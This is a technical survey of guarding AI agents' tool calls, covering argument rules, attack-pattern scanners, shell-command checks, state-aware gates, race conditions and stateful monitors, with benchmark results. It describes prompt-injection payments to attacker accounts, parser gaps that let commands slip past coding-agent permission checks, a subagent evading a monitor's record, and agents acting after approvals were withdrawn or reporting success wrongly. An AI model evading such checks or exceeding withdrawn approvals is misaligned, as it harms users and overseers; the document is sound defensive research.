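A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet stated conditions. The conditions can compare values, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The rule also sets whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. Progent tests the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it refuses any call that matches neither. The rent rule can be written in this language almost unchanged. But Progent's values are only numbers, strings,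 booleans and arrays, so a limit of 150,000 has no unit, and the rule's author still has to know which unit the tool uses.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have tampered with. As results come in, the model may propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

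A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refused. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks whether any call breaks this condition. If none does, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the first policy lets the agent pay the landlord up to 150,000 cents. After the agent reads the lease, the model can lower the maximum to 120,000, which is a narrowing. A fake letter might then trick the model into adding the attacker's account as an allowed recipient. The solver would find a payment that the new policy allows but the old one refused, and Progent would ask for approval.

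Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Progent approved every expansion automatically in this test, so the result doesn't depend on careful users. The first policy without updates brought attacks down to 2.5%, and human review brought them to zero. Another defence, which selected tools for each task but ignored their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and left more tasks unfinished, which is good evidence that the argument conditions matter.

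Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) got weaker results in *NOMOS*, where they ran Progent on the banking tasks with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy written from such a request cannot specify the recipient's account, so it allowed the attacker's account number.

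Yu and colleagues' own system takes its rules from the bank's written policy. One rule permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. It stopped every payment to the attacker, with a smaller drop in completed tasks, although with only 16 tasks that difference could be chance. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to a known payee instead of the attacker, which the rule allowed. The tenant's rule would likewise let the agent send the electricity money to the landlord.

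Rules that a model writes can also be faulty. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from two companies' policies and found structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Some of the faulty rules tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. In that case, a rule that allows a call only if the recipient is approved will refuse every call, while a rule that forbids calls to unknown recipients will never apply. In AgentDojo's messaging tasks, replacing one rule of the second kind with a broader one cut executed attacks from 15 in 105 runs to none. It also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, so the faulty rule had made the system look far more usable than it was.

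### Scanning every call for known attacks

Another option is to apply the same tests to every tool, as the gateway in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) does. A small library intercepts and holds each call. The gateway then extracts all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. Next it compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, which cover tricks such as adding a second command to a database query, reaching files outside a permitted folder or reading password files. Finally, it applies the operator's own policies, written in JSON Schema, a standard format for stating which values are valid. AEGIS then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

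The patterns would not stop a rent payment of 12,000, because nothing in its text looks like an attack. To stop it, the operator would have to write a policy that sets a maximum amount for send_money.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in Yuan and colleagues' test suite. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to produce a call.

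Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from published techniques, and their patterns target the same techniques. The suite therefore shows that AEGIS does what its developers built it to do, but provides little evidence about attacks they didn't have in mind. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, since 0.94⁴⁸ is roughly 0.05. Some categories are also very small. Data theft, for example, has only two cases. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through.

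The false alarm rate has a firmer basis, but a rate per call can be misleading. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that if each of n calls has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1.2%, a task of 50 calls has a 45% chance of at least one interruption. In practice the alarms would cluster, so an agent that queries databases all day would trigger more of them, while one that never does might trigger none.

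A larger test suggests that short lists of patterns can miss most dangerous commands. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared ways of checking shell commands on 220 dangerous and 329 safe examples. A baseline with 22 text patterns, separate from those in AEGIS, caught 17.3% of the dangerous commands and flagged no safe ones. CARE caught 75.9% and flagged 0.91% of the safe ones, with an average delay of 2.3 milliseconds. It unwraps and decodes each command, parses it, classifies what the program does, works out which files the paths refer to and compares the command with 139 patterns. It combines the results into a risk score and passes borderline cases to a language model.

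Most of the improvement came from interpreting the command. In a version of CARE without the language model, detection fell to 42.3% when Liu and colleagues removed the classification of programs and to 52.7% when they removed the analysis of paths. Still, 37% of attacks succeeded against that version in a separate test, in which a model wrote 600 attack commands and the researchers ran the permitted ones in a sandbox. The 22 simple patterns scored better than CARE on published exploit scripts, so the ranking also depends on the test set.

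In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, a gate that checked arguments, state and history refused 1,613 calls for breaking the policy. Argument values caused 252 of these refusals, or 16%. In the other cases, the agent had skipped an earlier step, lacked the customer's approval, used a tool meant for the customer or should not have made any such call. The gate could not have caught all 252 bad arguments from the call alone. The most common correction was to refund an order to its original payment method, which the gate had to look up. The 16% applies to small models and customer-service policies, and a bank with strict payment limits might see a much higher share.

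### When the argument is a program

Tools that run shell commands, database queries or code take a whole program as a single argument. The rent rule checks three values with known meanings, but a shell command can do almost anything the user can do, and its effect is hard to predict from its text.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the permission checks of eight widely used coding agents by running each command in an isolated container and comparing what it did with what the check had approved. All eight agents parse a command, decide whether to allow it, and then pass the original text to the shell, which parses it again. Sometimes the two parses differ, and the shell runs something that the check never evaluated.

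The check can also fail when both readings agree. Many programs that people use only to read files can also write files or start other programs when given certain options. Li tried 55 harmful commands of this type, and each of the eight checks approved between 9 and 47 of them. In one agent, approval also switched off a sandbox. With the sandbox left on, none of the 55 commands made lasting changes.

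Li's remedy, ShellPlan, accepts only part of the shell's language. It parses each command once into a structured plan, checks every program's options against a list of permitted ones, and runs exactly that plan, so no shell parses the text again. ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful test commands. An earlier prototype without the option lists allowed 32 of the 55, so accurate parsing alone is not enough.

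This strictness reduced the number of harmless tasks that ten models completed, from 93 of 100 without a check to 74 under ShellPlan. Most of the losses were in the smaller models, and six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. The guarantee does not cover commands that run a project's own code, such as its tests. The command for running tests is the same whether the test files are harmless or delete the user's documents.

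Database queries raise the same problem, because a statement that deletes all bookings before a certain date may remove nothing or everything, depending on what the table contains. If an agent only needs to read, the database can block its writes. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) opens its connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects writes however the model words them. An account without write permission is safer, because a program can sometimes turn off read-only mode for its own connection.

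Evidence for checking the statements themselves is harder to interpret. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), agents without restrictions submitted 166 statements that would have changed a database, while agents with a list of forbidden operations and permitted tables submitted none. But the restricted agents also had these rules in their prompt, and the statements were counted before any checker examined them, so the experiment shows that the agents followed the prompt and hardly tests the checker.

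Paths are simpler than programs, but their text doesn't always show where they lead either. A gate can detect from the text that "workspace/../.bashrc" leads out of the workspace, but not that "workspace/notes" does if that name is a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location. CARE looks this up in the file system. An identifier like that of the Railway volume doesn't show what it refers to, so the gate has to query the system that issued it.

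### Narrower tools and sandboxes

The most direct remedy is to give the agent a tool that can do less. A pay_rent tool with the landlord's account and the amount fixed in its code has no arguments to get wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes permissive tools, which check little beyond whether a call is well formed, from self-enforcing tools, which reject any call the policy forbids. A permissive tool for cancelling flights may check only that the reservation exists, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error. Narrow tools take work to build, though, and an agent with a shell may be able to bypass them.

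Typed arguments are a reasonable compromise where a fixed tool would be too rigid. For example, a payment tool can require a currency from a list and an amount in whole cents, which lets the agent pay different bills but rules out many possible errors. Types cannot help much when the argument is a free-form command.

The code analysis and small sandboxes that Adam and colleagues propose are another option. The sandboxes are necessary because the analysis takes place before any call and has to assume that write_file could write anywhere. The researchers compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with a wanted and an unwanted version:

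| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change to .bashrc that the user had asked for and let a tool send out usage data about private code. Adam and colleagues' combination got all six right. However, this was a demonstration on three recorded sessions, and the researchers supplied the correct policy each time. The prototype works only for tools written in Rust, and its analysis cannot follow effects into shell commands, databases or web services.

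The prototype therefore runs each shell command with all file changes held in a temporary layer and inspects them before making them permanent, rather than trying to predict the command's effect. This works well for files, but a payment can't be held back this way once the bank has received it. Because the prototype can restrict network access only by domain, a sandbox that lets the agent reach the bank to pay 1,200 also lets it request a payment of 12,000. So sandboxes complement argument rules well for shell commands but are a poor substitute for them in payments.

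### The same rent twice

None of these improvements would help an argument rule distinguish the tenant's second rent payment from the first. Both payments have the same arguments, so any argument rule that allows the first must also allow the second, however many conditions its author adds.

A rule that checks only an argument's value also can't take into account where that value came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that is safe to send if its text draws only on a public document, but unsafe if it also draws on a confidential file and an outsider's text. The recipient may be the same in both cases, and a summary of confidential data may contain no telltale words.

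A developer could make duplicate payments easier to recognize by adding an argument for each payment's purpose, such as "rent for May". But the first and second payments for May would still have the same arguments, so the label helps only a gate or a bank that keeps a record of payments.

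## How can a check take account of the current state of a system?

To stop a rent payment that would overdraw the account, a gate has to read the balance before it allows the payment. This works well when a program can look up the relevant facts, although they may change between the lookup and the payment.

### A gate for cancelling flights

A well-studied example comes from the airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. The agent can call cancel_reservation, which takes a reservation number, checks that the reservation exists, and then cancels it.

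The airline's written policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, is much stricter. It also warns the agent that "The API does not check these for the agent". A gate can check them instead:

```
allow cancel_reservation(id) when
    the customer has not flown any part of the trip
    and at least one of these is true:
        the customer booked within the last 24 hours
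        the airline cancelled the flight
        the cabin is business class
        the customer has insurance that covers the reason
otherwise refuse, and name the condition that failed
```

*The Agent Knew* (2026) includes a test conversation in which a customer wants to cancel a flight from New York to Orlando and expects a full refund as a silver member. The reservation, M20IZO, is for an economy seat without insurance, and the customer booked it three days earlier. None of the four conditions holds, and silver membership makes no difference under the policy, so the gate would refuse. An argument rule could check only "M20IZO", which doesn't indicate the fare or the booking date.

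### The airline experiment

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu measured what such gates achieve. They define a gate as a function

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

that calls no model, changes nothing and reads only records that the agent could read too.

Reddy and his co-authors wrote four gates and tested them on a corrected set of 50 airline tasks, with five attempts per task. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and another model played the customer. An attempt succeeded if the database ended in the right state.

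In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The agent could therefore cancel a non-refundable ticket and report the task as completed, and nothing in the transcript would alert the operator.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
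| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking calls helps an agent finish more tasks because a forbidden cancellation usually ruins the task, while a refusal lets the agent try again. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

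The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for its improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and the researchers did not repeat the test.

The gates were particularly useful against false claims. In one task, the customer gave a false booking time to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. Stating the rule more forcefully would probably not have helped, because the customer had misled the model about the facts. But a refusal doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

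Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The baggage gate was almost always wrong, although it was as deterministic as the others. A gate gives the same answer every time, even when its author has misread the policy. The cancellation gate's perfect score is good evidence that its rule is correct, but the 161 rejections include repeated attempts at the same tasks, and the researchers wrote the gates and tested them on one set of tasks.

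They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but their removal test supports this only weakly. When they removed that gate from a set of five, success fell by 2 points, and removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6.

Newer models have superseded both gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested six other models on the airline tasks, with a gate that combines code checks and a model's judgments about the conversation. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four models and fell for two. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gate sent back a proposal only about once every twelve runs. A gate can't raise success much when the agent rarely proposes a forbidden call. It may still be worth having, since PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

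### Tools that enforce their own rules

The benchmark's retail tools mostly enforce their own rules, unlike the airline's permissive cancellation tool. For example, before cancelling an order, the retail tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it changes nothing and immediately returns an error to the agent.

Gates did not measurably improve success in the retail tasks. Successful attempts fell from 40 of 64 to 37 with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, another benchmark whose tools usually report bad calls, a simple gate rejected no calls in 200 tasks.

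A company that controls its own tools should therefore consider putting the rule inside them, where it also covers scripts, employees and any agent that reaches the tool by another route. But every policy change then means editing code that can move money or delete records. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) made the same five changes to a budget policy in two ways. The changes took 22 lines of this sensitive code when the policy was inside the tool, and 4 such lines plus 18 lines of policy when it was in a separate file. The examples are small and Peng and Wu chose them, but the direction of the difference is plausible. If a tool belongs to someone else, a gate may be the only option.

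### When the state changes after the check

Suppose two family members made a business-class booking a week ago without insurance. One asks an airline agent to cancel it, and the other asks a different agent to move it to economy.

| Step | First agent | Second agent | Cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gate reads the cabin and allows the cancellation | – | business |
| 2 | – | moves the booking to economy | economy |
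| 3 | cancel_reservation runs | – | economy |

The gate's result was correct at step 1, but by step 3 the airline has cancelled an economy ticket that its policy does not allow anyone to cancel. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also arises when two agents each make a payment that is within a shared cap by itself, but the two payments together exceed it.

The problem is much older than AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it contributed to a large outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Two ordinary automated programs were updating the network addresses of a database service. Each program checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the plan in use. One ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it wrote, so it replaced a new plan with a much older one. The other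 program then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service's main regional endpoint. New connections failed for nearly three hours.

Agents make such gaps longer, because a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a fact and acting on it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs software across many machines. Several services were running a faulty version, and Agent A listed them for repair. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, so it read the current version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired the services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and would have received real traffic at the next release.

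Rechecking the version when agent B wrote would not have helped, because the service still had the faulty version then. The outdated information was agent A's list. Agent A saw the new copy in its final check but decided it was outside the task. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

Researchers have only recently begun to study this problem in language-model agents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) found two papers on it, one of which showed the race in ten open-source browser agents. In the earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks with at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could go wrong if the state changed between calls. In their messaging tasks, combining the reading tool and the acting tool into one cut the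 average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A shorter gap makes an accident less likely, but another program can still change the data within 0.07 seconds. Their agent used GPT-4o, which is now long out of date.

Stronger models have the same weakness unless someone tells them about the change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents 18 tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. The instructions permitted the final change only if the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the agent made the change anyway:

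| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable 5 are lower because they exclude runs its provider refused. The first column is a slightly unfair measure, because the models' ordinary tools could have revealed only 14 of the 36 changes. Even in those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The models nearly always complied with a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol reliably checked for one.

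### Checking and writing together

The most reliable remedy is to make the check and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt. Databases have long offered several ways to do this. Two of them look like this for the family's booking:

```
-- cancel only if the record is still at the version the agent read
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'K7P2QD' AND version = 17;

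-- cancel only if the policy's conditions still hold
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'K7P2QD' AND flown = false AND cabin = 'business';
```

The database increases the version number whenever anyone changes the record. After the second agent moves the booking to economy, the version is 18 and the cabin is no longer business, so neither command changes anything and the gate can report a refusal.

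A third way is to use a transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Within one transaction, the gate reads the record, applies the policy in ordinary code and writes the change. In a strict enough mode, the database cancels the transaction if someone else has changed the data the gate read.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They scripted 3,520 calls for each method and made changes occur in the gap before the write. Some changes made the call unsafe, while others, such as an added audit entry, did not.

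| Method | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes that blocked the call | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | all | none | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check just before the write | all | none | 0.30 ms |
| Version number recorded by the runtime | none | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Conditions inside the write | none | none | 0.19 ms |
| Check and write in one transaction | none | none | 0.68 ms |

The time differences are trivial compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. The separate check looks useless here because the researchers made every change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check ended in an unsafe write, compared with up to 66% of attempts without any check. A separate check therefore protects reasonably well against accidental changes, but not against an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

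Version checks are easy to add and need no knowledge of the policy, but without that knowledge they refuse many harmless calls. The 80% reflects the mix of changes the researchers chose, and a database that changes less often would produce fewer refusals. The version number should come from the program that ran the earlier read, not from the model. When Zheng and colleagues let small models supply the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes matched the new version. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there's no good reason to rely on them for this.

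Conditions inside the write allow more legitimate work, but they protect only against the problems their author thought of. The researchers tested five more hazards that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the conditions stopped none of them. The version check stopped three. The other two involved changes in a different table, which left the record's version number unchanged.

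In one case, a file was deleted just after another job had started to use it. Allowing the deletion only if nothing referred to the file worked when the other job's reference was already in the database. This condition failed in all 100 trials in which the other job was adding its reference at the same moment. Making both programs lock the file's record first fixed the problem, because one then had to wait for the other.

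The wording of a refusal also affects whether the agent repeats an unsafe call. When the refusal mentioned only a changed version and the agent got a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agent retried the unsafe call in 48.2% of cases. When the refusal named the failed condition and gave its current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

A lock should cover the check and the write, but usually not the time the model spends thinking. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents that held locks for a whole task often ended up waiting for each other and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn. Letting agents run freely and restarting any that hit a conflict was slower than taking turns. Their own system, which notifies an agent of a relevant change and lets it repair its plan, was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns. However, it relies on the model's judgment, and in 5% of trials a notified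 agent misjudged whether the change mattered. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where a wasted model run costs more than waiting, so the choice depends partly on the model's price.

### When two systems hold the facts

A single transaction works only if one database holds everything the check needs. Often an approval is in one service and the record to change is in another. If a gate checks the approval in the first service and then writes to the second, someone can withdraw the approval before the write.

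Santos-Grueiro tested a way around this. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact change, and the service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same step as the write. This blocked every change whose approval the owner had withdrawn, even when the withdrawal came after the first check. A gate that only read both services missed those later withdrawals. However, both services have to support such permits, and many outside services don't.

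### Verifying the result before the next step

If a tool offers no conditional writes or transactions, a program can at least read the state again after each call and stop if the state isn't as expected. This check would have saved the files that Gemini CLI tried to move into a folder that did not exist. It works best when each step depends on the one before, because it stops one failure from causing many more.

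Reading the result after a call is too late to prevent the first harmful call, and it can miss the harm. After a forbidden flight cancellation, the record shows a cancelled reservation, as the agent expects. The result can also be out of date, because many systems answer queries from copies that lag behind the main database. A payment may be missing only because the copy hasn't been updated yet, in which case an agent that pays again will pay twice.

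### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate cannot complete its check, for example because the database doesn't respond or the gate's code crashes. The gates in the airline experiment fail open, meaning the harness records the error and lets the call run. The researchers chose this because a bug in a gate should not block legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro's system fails closed and refuses a change whenever required evidence is missing.

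Which is better depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful when the check fails, H the cost of a harmful call and D the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing open has the lower expected cost when

pH < (1 − p)D

Suppose a wrong payment costs the tenant 10,000 and a late one incurs a fee of 50. If one call in a thousand is harmful, failing open costs an average of 10 per call and failing closed costs about 50. If one call in a hundred is harmful, failing open costs an average of 100 per call, while failing closed still costs about 50.

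Estimating p from ordinary use is risky because an attacker who finds an argument that crashes the gate can send a harmful call at that moment, which makes p close to 1. For payments and deletions, failing closed is usually the safer default, particularly when the gate reads the same database that the tool writes to. If that database is down, the write would have failed anyway, so refusing the call does little harm. Failing open makes more sense for a call that only reads harmless data or is easy to undo.

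A limit on refusals can have a similar effect to failing open. The gate in *Think Before You Act* sends a proposed change back at most twice, then lets the next proposal run unchecked. This prevents endless loops like the one in the airline experiment, but an agent that keeps trying can get a forbidden call through. Stopping the task or asking a person would also prevent the loop, without letting an unchecked change run.

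A check can also fail by returning a wrong answer, which neither setting covers. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass the account system behind it if requests to that system failed. During the outage, the account system returned invalid data instead, so the Support Center locked out legitimate customers.

### What a gate needs to know

The benchmark gives a gate direct access to every reservation, but a gate in front of an outside service needs its own access to the relevant records, ideally read-only. If it relies on the agent to report a balance or a booking date, it inherits the agent's mistakes and any false claims the agent has accepted. Peng and Wu also point out that the owner of the data has to cooperate, because a gate can't keep a fact from changing unless the system that stores it provides a way to do so.

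The data must also be current. Programs often keep a local copy of permissions to save time, but in the PostgreSQL tests, a gate that used such a copy kept allowing calls after someone withdrew the permission. A gate should read the most important facts from the main database, even if this takes a few milliseconds longer.

Some facts a gate needs aren't in any record. A gate can look up whether a customer bought insurance, but whether the insurance covers the cancellation depends on the reason the customer gives in the conversation. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates facts that code can compute from structured data from facts that a model has to extract from text. A gate that needs extracted facts can still apply its rule consistently, but its answer is only as reliable as the model's extraction.

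Perhaps the most important missing fact is whether a resource is in production, which the ID of PocketOS's volume did not show. Someone has to record that information where the gate can read it and the agent can't change it. Treating anything without a label as production is sensible, since a mistake would usually result in an unnecessary refusal.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments shows how useful the distinction is. Coding agents fixed a bug and then published the result through a service with separate approvals for production and staging. The owner withdrew the production approval without telling the agents. When the service did not check approvals, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. When it did, it refused every attempt to publish to production, and the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. Their instructions had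 named staging as the fallback, so they still had something useful to do after the refusal.

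## How can a policy depend on what the agent has already done?

A check that keeps a record of earlier calls can stop the tenant's second rent payment, which neither an argument rule nor a balance check can do. A policy that uses such a record is stateful, meaning that its decision depends on earlier calls and their results.

Stateful policies can also stop combinations of different calls. Suppose the agent reads the tenant's bank statement to find out when the tenant last paid rent, and then posts a question about late rent on a public forum. The tenant would be happy with either call alone, but once the agent has read the statement, it may include the account number or the balance in the post. The calls are safe in the opposite order, because the agent writes the post before it has read anything private.

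### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. He models the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a table of permitted moves between them. The automaton takes each step the program is about to make as an input. If the table has a move for that input from the automaton's current state, the automaton makes the move and the program continues. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

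Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For the tenant's agent, it could look like this:

| State of the automaton | Agent reads a private file | Agent posts publicly | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing private read | allow, and change state | allow | allow |
| private file read | allow | refuse | allow |

The automaton needs to store only one bit here, not the calls themselves. Preventing the double payment also takes one bit, with one state for "May rent unpaid" and another for "May rent sent". The automaton should change state when the payment request goes out. If it waited for the bank's confirmation, a lost confirmation would leave it in "unpaid" and the agent could pay again.

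Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation shows within a finite part of a run and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and s[..i] the first i steps of a run s. Γ is a safety property if, for every run s,

s ∉ Γ ⟹ there is an i such that, for every continuation t, s[..i] followed by t ∉ Γ

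Rules that base permission on earlier accesses belong to this class, as Basin (2012) notes. The rule "The agent must eventually pay the rent" does not belong to it, because however long the agent has waited, it may still pay. A monitor can refuse a wrong payment but can't make the agent send the right one. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because refusing calls doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

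A ban on leaks is also outside the class. Whether the forum post reveals the balance depends on whether the agent would have written something else if the balance had been different, and a single run can't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as no public posts after reading a private file. Such a rule also blocks harmless posts, so much of the work on stateful policies for agents is about preventing leaks while refusing fewer harmless calls.

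A less drastic rule comes from finance, where an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash formalized this rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) by grouping files by company and competing companies into classes. An analyst may open a file if she has already opened files from the same company, or if she has opened none from any company in that company's class.

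A new analyst can therefore open any file. Once she opens one from Oil Company A or Oil Company B, she loses access to the other oil company's files but can still open Bank A's. The computer has to record who has opened what, because a fixed label on the file or the analyst can't express a restriction that depends on her earlier choices.

Brewer and Nash also identified two loopholes that matter for agents. First, an analyst with access to Oil Company A and Bank A could copy the oil company's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash's rule for writing therefore keeps each company's confidential information in its own files. Second, if the computer keeps a separate record for each program instead of each person, an analyst could open the competitor's files by using another program. Likewise, an agent could get around its own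 record by starting a subagent with an empty one.

### A policy for each request

A bank can write the Chinese Wall rule once, but a general assistant gets a different task with each request. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, therefore writes a new stateful policy every time. Before the agent starts, a language model receives only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools, so no outsider's text can influence the policy, as with Progent's first policy. The model drafts the policy, reviews it against a checklist and corrects it.

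From then on, a program compares each proposed call with the policy. If it blocks a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent instead of prompting the user, and the agent can try something else.

The policy is a pattern of permitted call sequences. It can require one call before another, offer a choice between calls, allow repetition, or let two sub-tasks interleave while each keeps its own order. It can also save the result of a call under a name and compare later arguments with it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", with invented tool names, a policy could be:

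```
list_invoices@inv . pay_invoice(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(amount_due))

def amount_due(amount):
    return amount == inv.result["Acme"]
```

The dot means "then", and @inv saves the list of invoices as inv. The policy fixes the vendor because the user named it. The amount isn't in the request, so the policy refers to a list the agent hasn't read yet.

Sapien turns this pattern into an automaton with three states, which are "start", "list read" and "paid". Suppose that the user owes Acme 480 and another supplier, Birch, 210. The automaton would handle a rather erratic agent as follows:

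| Proposed call | State before | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay_invoice(Acme, 480) | start | refuse | agent has not read the list |
| list_invoices() | start | allow | Sapien saves the result as inv |
| pay_invoice(Birch, 210) | list read | refuse | wrong vendor |
| pay_invoice(Acme, 4,800) | list read | refuse | amount differs from the invoice |
| pay_invoice(Acme, 480) | list read | allow | all conditions hold |
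| pay_invoice(Acme, 480) | paid | refuse | no permitted calls remain |

The last row is the double payment that argument rules can't detect. However, each Sapien policy covers only one task. If the user repeats the request an hour later, Sapien writes a new policy whose automaton is back at "start". A second payment can then go through if the invoice list still shows 480 as due. Timeouts are also a risk, because Sapien advances the automaton only when a call returns. If a payment times out and the harness doesn't report it, the automaton stays at "list read" and allows another payment.

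Keeping track of calls gets harder when a call could belong to either of two sub-tasks. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the agent has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and answer a question from Bob, and both sub-tasks begin with an inbox search. The agent searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme". The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so either result could belong to either sub-task, and Sapien keeps both possible assignments. When the agent forwards message 9, the message passes the test for an Acme invoice under only one assignment, so Sapien discards the other. It then checks the reply to Bob against the assignment that remains.

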